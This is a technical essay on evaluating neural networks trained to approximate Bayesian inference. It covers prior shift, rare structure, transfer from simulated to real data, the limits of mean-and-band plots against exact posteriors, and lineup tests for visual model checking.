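A network that matches the exact posterior has learned inference for only one prior. The prior matters most when data are scarce, which is also when people most want a Bayesian answer. Suppose a network has learned the slope example perfectly for slopes from N(0, 1), and someone uses it where slopes come from N(3, 1). After one observation at x = 1, its mean is 1.5 too low, and its prediction is 0.75 nats from the exact answer for the new prior. After 100 observations, the difference is only 0.0004 nats.

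Zhu and colleagues tried to make the prior adjustable. Their network reads 20 example datasets of 50 points each, whose parameters come from the same prior, before it reads the dataset of interest. They trained it on linear regression with eight weights, drawn from a Gaussian whose mean was between −8 and 8. Within that range, the network's predictions were very close to the exact ones. It performed about as well as an MCMC sampler that was given the same 20 datasets and the form of the model but had to infer the mean. A version without the example datasets did consistently worse.

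Outside the range, with little data, the network was closer to the exact answer than the MCMC sampler was. This doesn't mean that the network was better at Bayesian inference, because the sampler's prior ruled out means beyond 8, so it was computing the correct posterior for the wrong prior. Zhu and colleagues conjecture that the network extrapolates to priors it has not encountered.

They also used known answers to test whether the network wrongly treats the points from all the datasets as evidence about a single set of weights. They computed the exact predictions under that assumption with MCMC, and the network's predictions were much closer to those of the correct model.

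Heavy-tailed priors were harder. The weights were drawn from a Student-t distribution, whose tails get heavier as its degrees of freedom ν fall. A network trained only at log ν = 3, which is close to a Gaussian, was still accurate at log ν = 1 but not reliably below that. At log ν = 0 the distribution has no mean. Networks trained on a mixture that included much heavier tails were nearly exact everywhere. The MCMC sampler with the same range of priors succeeded and failed in nearly the same cases, which suggests that much of the network's error came from its limited prior rather than poor approximation.

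Luo tested a different kind of shift, in which the right structure is in the prior but rare. The simulated outcomes depended partly on sin(x₃x₄), where neither variable has any effect on average without the other. Luo trained networks that differed only in how often their training data contained interactions of this sort. With 800 observations and a signal variance five times the noise variance, the networks detected the two variables in the following share of cases:

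| Share of such interactions in training | 0% | 1% | 3% | 12% | 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detection of x₃ and x₄ | 1% | 6% | 12% | 57% | 82% |

Exact inference also needs more data to accept a rare structure, but not much more. Luo proved that the evidence required, measured as the sample size times the squared effect strength divided by the noise variance, grows with the logarithm of the structure's rarity. Reducing the structure's share of the prior from 30% to 12% should therefore add only a few units, but the networks needed roughly 250 more. They had not learned the rare structure well, so their error on it was much larger than an average over the whole prior would suggest.

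A related theorem of Luo's shows that a network can be wrong on essentially every dataset from one particular truth and still have a tiny training loss, so a small average gap doesn't establish that the network is accurate for every truth. In the slope example, slopes within 0.01 of 0.8 make up about 0.6% of the prior. With enough observations to locate the slope that precisely, a network could be wrong by one nat on every dataset generated with those slopes, and its average loss would rise by less than 0.006. The theorem concerns what the loss can guarantee, and nothing suggests that training tends to produce such a gap.

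### From simulated tasks to real data

A benchmark with known answers can't measure how well a method transfers to real data. Researchers can only check whether the methods rank in the same order on real data.

On 7,200 simulated datasets whose functions came from outside the training prior, about 7% of the variables that Luo's larger network selected were irrelevant. That share rose to 23% when Luo kept the simulated functions but took the input variables from four real datasets. The other methods also got worse, and at least 74% of their selections were irrelevant, so the network stayed well ahead. Real input variables are strongly correlated, which makes it hard for any method to tell which of them matter.

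When the outcomes were real as well, the results were more mixed. Luo added shuffled copies of real columns, which are irrelevant by construction. The network selected two variables on average, and only 11% of its selections were shuffled columns, compared with 39% for the lasso, a standard linear method. But it predicted worse than TabPFN, which uses every column. On the simulated data, the smaller network's error had been 5% lower than TabPFN's, whereas on the real data the errors of Luo's two networks were 30% to 33% higher than TabPFN's. Most of the difference came from one dataset, in which the outcome depends a little on each of many neighbouring wavelengths in the infrared spectra of meat samples. The training prior assumes that only a few variables matter and never generates data like this. On a dataset about superconductors, where a few variables were enough, the larger network predicted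 better than the lasso.

Zhu and colleagues tested their network on weather records, predicting air temperature from place, elevation and time. The extra datasets came from the same region in other periods. When the training data covered all of 2019, two extra datasets improved the average log score on held-out data from −2.02 to −2.33 (lower is better), and the improvement was the same size on data from 2020. In a harder test, they trained on the first half of 2019 and tested on the second. On held-out data from the end of the training period, the extra datasets improved the score from −1.28 to −2.06. On the second half of the year, they worsened it from −0.39 to 7.13 and made the squared error about 180 times larger.

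The network had been almost indistinguishable from exact inference on the simulated benchmark, so there was no sign of this failure there. Held-out data from the training period were also misleading, because the version that failed scored better on them. The training settings that Zhu and colleagues tried ranked in nearly the opposite order on those data and on the second half of the year.

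## What plots against ground truth can and cannot show

When researchers know the exact answer, they often plot a model's predictions against it. The usual figure has one input on the horizontal axis and the outcome on the vertical axis. Dots mark a few observed points, a line shows the model's mean, and a shaded band extends two standard deviations above and below it. The researchers draw a reference on top, such as the mean and band of an exact Gaussian process or of a long sampling run.

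In *Neural Processes*, Garnelo, Schwarz and colleagues (2018) plotted curves sampled from their model after 1, 10 and 100 observations, with the true curve in black. Yao and colleagues limited their 2019 regression tests of Bayesian neural networks to one input variable so that they could plot the reference from Hamiltonian Monte Carlo. Foong and colleagues drew their model's mean, band and sampled curves in blue, and only the mean and band of the exact Gaussian process in purple.

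### Errors that stand out

Three kinds of error are easy to see in the figure. One is severe underfitting, where the predicted mean misses the observed points. An online tutorial, *The Neural Process Family*, describes this as the weakness of the simplest neural processes, which average their summaries of the observations.

A plot can also show that a model's uncertainty band fails to widen away from the data. Yao and colleagues' plots show this for probabilistic backpropagation, even though its mean looks identical to the reference's and it had the best test log-likelihood on their gap data.

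The third is incoherent function samples. Foong and colleagues point out that samples from the attentive neural process have kinks that the smooth training functions never had. Their figure also shows how this model's predictions break down outside the range of inputs used in training. The lower bound on its log-likelihood confirms the breakdown but doesn't show what it looks like. On Matérn-5/2 tasks, the bound falls from −0.73 to −1.39 per point, while their convolutional model stays at −0.58.

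### A large error that looks small

Suppose a model's mean is correct everywhere, but its band is slightly too wide in a gap in the data and much too narrow next to a data point. The plot is 6 cm tall, and its vertical axis runs from −3 to 3.

| | In the gap | Next to a data point |
|---|---|---|
| True standard deviation | 1.0 | 0.10 |
| Predicted standard deviation | 1.2 | 0.05 |
| Distance between the edges of the two bands | 4 mm | 1 mm |
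| Share of outcomes inside the predicted band | 98% | 68% |
| KL divergence from the truth | 0.03 nats | 0.81 nats |

A reader would notice the error in the gap at once but could easily miss the one next to the data point, which adds 27 times as much to the KL divergence. The divergence depends on the ratio of the standard deviations, while the figure shows their difference. Similarly, if the standard deviation is right, a mean that is 0.1 too high adds 0.005 nats in the gap and 0.5 nats next to the data point.

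### How well people judge distances between curves

People also misjudge the distances that the figure does show. When two curves climb steeply, viewers tend to judge the shortest distance between them instead of the vertical one, so a band that climbs at 60 degrees on the page looks about half as wide as a level band of the same vertical width. Vanderplas and Hofmann (2015), in *Signs of the Sine Illusion*, found that this effect, called the sine illusion, can dramatically change the conclusions people draw from a plot.

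Knittel, Awuah and colleagues (2024) measured the effect in *Gridlines Mitigate Sine Illusion in Line Charts*. In about 50,000 trials, 31 participants compared the vertical gap between two lines at two positions. They chose the larger gap 66.5% of the time on plain charts, compared with 50% expected from guessing. Gridlines raised this to 72.1%, and dotted lines lowered it to 61.2%. Across all the charts, accuracy was 89% when the larger gap was where the lines were flatter and 61% when it was where they were steeper.

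At any one input, the model's band and the reference band usually have similar slopes, so the illusion should affect both about equally. It matters more when a reader compares widths at different inputs, for example to judge whether the band widens away from the data.

### What a band leaves out

A mean and a standard deviation don't determine a distribution. Suppose the true distribution at some input has two equal peaks at −0.995 and 0.995, each with a standard deviation of 0.1. Its mean is 0 and its standard deviation is 1, so a plot of the mean and standard deviation shows the same line and band as for N(0, 1). But predicting N(0, 1) gives an expected log density 1.61 nats lower than predicting the true distribution, and values near the plotted mean almost never occur.

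Bands don't show the tails either. A Student-t distribution with three degrees of freedom has 4.0% of its probability outside the two-standard-deviation band, close to the Gaussian's 4.6%. But its outcomes fall more than six standard deviations from the mean about once in 500 cases, while a Gaussian's do so about once in 500 million.

Bands also do not show how outcomes at different inputs vary together. The exact Gaussian process and the version with its correlations removed have the same mean and band at every input, so their plots would look identical, although the second scores 2.06 nats per point worse on the Matérn-5/2 tasks of Foong and colleagues.

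Readers also need to know what a band represents. *The Neural Process Family* shades one standard deviation on each side, while Foong and colleagues shade two. A band may describe either the function or a new outcome, which includes noise. In the slope example at x = 1, the standard deviation is 0.71 for the function and 1.22 for a new outcome, so comparing a method's band for one with the true band for the other would make a perfect method look badly wrong.

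### What the reference curve stands for

Researchers use the label "ground truth" for several different things.

| What the figure shows as the truth | What exact inference would give | What a mismatch in one panel can mean |
|---|---|---|
| A function that the tester chose | No guaranteed match | The function may be untypical of the prior |
| One function drawn from the prior | A band that contains the function at about 95% of inputs, averaged over many tasks | Some misses are normal |
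| The exact posterior predictive distribution | The same mean and band everywhere | An error in the method, or in the reference if it comes from sampling |

Garnelo and colleagues drew one true curve in each panel. The sampled curves came to resemble it as the number of observations grew, which shows that the model learns from data but not that the spread among the samples is right. If a model's standard deviation is half the correct one, its two-standard-deviation band still contains the true function at about 68% of inputs. Because the functions are smooth, the misses come in long stretches, so a panel may have one long miss or none. One curve per task is still useful if the tester counts the misses over hundreds of tasks, but that is a coverage test and doesn't need the plots.

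A function that the tester chose is harder to interpret. Yao and colleagues used a cubic that varies less than is typical under their prior, and a reader who saw only that example might prefer the overconfident method.

### A few tasks with one input

A paper has room for only a few panels. *Uncertainty in Neural Processes* (2020), which compares models that fill in missing parts of images, relies heavily on displayed samples but lacks the space to show large collections of them, as it acknowledges. It also reports held-out log-likelihoods, but notes that they don't directly measure the quality or diversity of samples.

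Choosing which panels to print can hide a method's failures. If a method looks good on only one task in five, a researcher who plots 20 tasks has a 79% chance of finding at least three good panels to print. Choosing panels at random removes that bias, but a few panels still give a poor estimate of how often the method fails. If it fails on a tenth of all tasks, three random panels have a 73% chance of showing no failure, compared with 4% for 30 panels.

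Performance with one input is also a poor guide to performance with fifty. Suppose a band is accurate except in the outer 10% of the axis. With fifty such inputs, all of them would be in their accurate ranges in only 0.5% of the space. A plot that varies one input and fixes the other 49 covers only one line through that space.

### Better figures

The simplest improvement is to pick the tasks at random before looking at any results, and to print as many as will fit.

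A second plot can show the difference from the reference on a scale that reflects its effect on the KL divergence. For the mean, this is the error divided by the exact standard deviation. For the width, it is the logarithm of the ratio of the predicted standard deviation to the exact one. In the example above, the error in the gap becomes 0.18 and the error next to the data point becomes −0.69, so the error that adds more to the KL divergence now looks larger. One can also plot the KL divergence at each input.

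*Variations of Q-Q Plots* (Loy, Follett and Hofmann, 2015) tested plots for checking whether data are Gaussian and found a drawback to plotting differences. The ordinary versions plot the sorted data against the values expected from a Gaussian, which should give a straight line if the data are Gaussian. Another version subtracts the line, so that viewers no longer have to judge distances from a slope. Loy and colleagues expected this to help, but viewers detected fewer non-Gaussian samples with it, 24 out of 48 compared with 28 or 29 for the ordinary versions. Many viewers had focused on points just outside a shaded 95% band, although a few such points are expected even when the data are Gaussian. A plot of differences therefore needs a band that accounts for all the points together, like the simultaneous bands on rank plots. When the reference and the model's predictions both come from formulas,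 there is no random error to allow for. If the model's standard deviation is estimated from 100 draws, it will typically be off by about 7% from chance alone.

A number beside each panel, such as the KL divergence from the reference averaged over the inputs, helps when the panels are hard to compare by eye. SGHMC was the sampler that Yao and colleagues thought looked most like the reference. On their sparse dataset, its 95% intervals had an average width of 2.62, compared with 1.79 for the reference and 1.50 for an ensemble. The ensemble was closer to the reference on width and prediction error, while SGHMC was closer on test log-likelihood. Each method's divergence from the reference would have shown directly which was closer overall.

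Figures should also include sampled functions, ideally next to samples from the reference, because an uncertainty band can't show kinks in those functions or missing correlation between their values at different inputs. A prior-data fitted network predicts the output at each input separately, so a smooth band from one is not evidence that functions sampled from it are smooth.

### Lineups

*Statistical Inference for Exploratory Data Analysis and Model Diagnostics* (Buja, Cook and colleagues, 2009) turns looking at plots into a formal test, modelled on a police lineup. The tester simulates 19 datasets from the model under test, plots them the same way as the real data, and puts the real plot at a random position among them. A viewer who has not seen the real data picks the plot that looks most different. If the model is right, the viewer picks the real plot with probability 1/20, so a correct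 pick has a p-value of 0.05.

Using several viewers makes the test stronger. If two out of five independent viewers pick the real plot, the p-value is about 0.02. Viewers who see the same lineup aren't fully independent, though, because one plot may look odd by chance and they may all pick it.

When the exact posterior is available, a tester can check a model's function samples by showing viewers 20 panels. Nineteen each show a few curves drawn from the exact posterior for the same observations, and one shows curves from the model. If viewers can pick out the model's panel, its samples are visibly wrong. Redrawing every panel for each viewer makes the picks independent. Mean-and-band plots don't suit this test because the exact band is the same in all 19 panels.

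When the exact posterior is unavailable, the tester can hide the true function among 19 functions sampled from the model and ask viewers to pick it out. This is a visual version of simulation-based calibration, so the task has to come from the model's own prior. Viewers may recognise a hand-picked function even when inference is exact, because it is untypical of the prior.

All the panels must look alike apart from the data. Some figures show real data in one colour and simulated data in another, and *Colour Blinded by the Noise* (2026) objects that this builds the difference into the plot, so nobody can test whether it is visible. The standard figure has the same problem because it draws the model in blue and the reference in purple. The `lineup` function, described in R Documentation's *The line-up protocol*, places the real data at random among the panels (20 by default).

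People judging lineups may miss problems that a numerical test can find. In *A Plot is Worth a Thousand Tests*, Li, Cook and colleagues (2023) had 443 people judge lineups of residual plots, which show a regression's errors against its predictions. The real plots all came from misspecified models. When the model had missed a curve, the viewers' choices rejected it in 32% of lineups, while a standard test for curvature rejected it in 69%. When the noise level varied, the viewers' rate was 56% and the test's was 76%. Viewers were also slightly better at spotting noise that varied in a triangular pattern when the triangle pointed one way than the other.

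Li and colleagues count viewers' lower sensitivity as an advantage because formal tests reject models over flaws too small to matter. That reasoning works for residual plots, but not for a band that is half the correct width next to a data point, where an error that is hard to see is still serious. The formal tests also did well in their experiment because each one targeted the flaw that was present. Tests designed for other flaws usually did much worse, whereas viewers didn't need to be told what to look for.

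Loy and colleagues had found the opposite ranking. Their lineups rejected 12 of 24 non-Gaussian samples, and the best classical test rejected 8. Part of the advantage arose because they estimated the spread of the simulated data from the middle half of the real sample, which outliers barely affect, while the classical tests used the ordinary variance.

In the two-error example, the scale of the panels would probably matter more than the number of viewers. Viewers would find it hard to pick sampled curves that spread 1 mm too little next to a data point out of a lineup on the original axis. The tester could draw a second lineup of only the region around that point, with the vertical axis stretched to fit.
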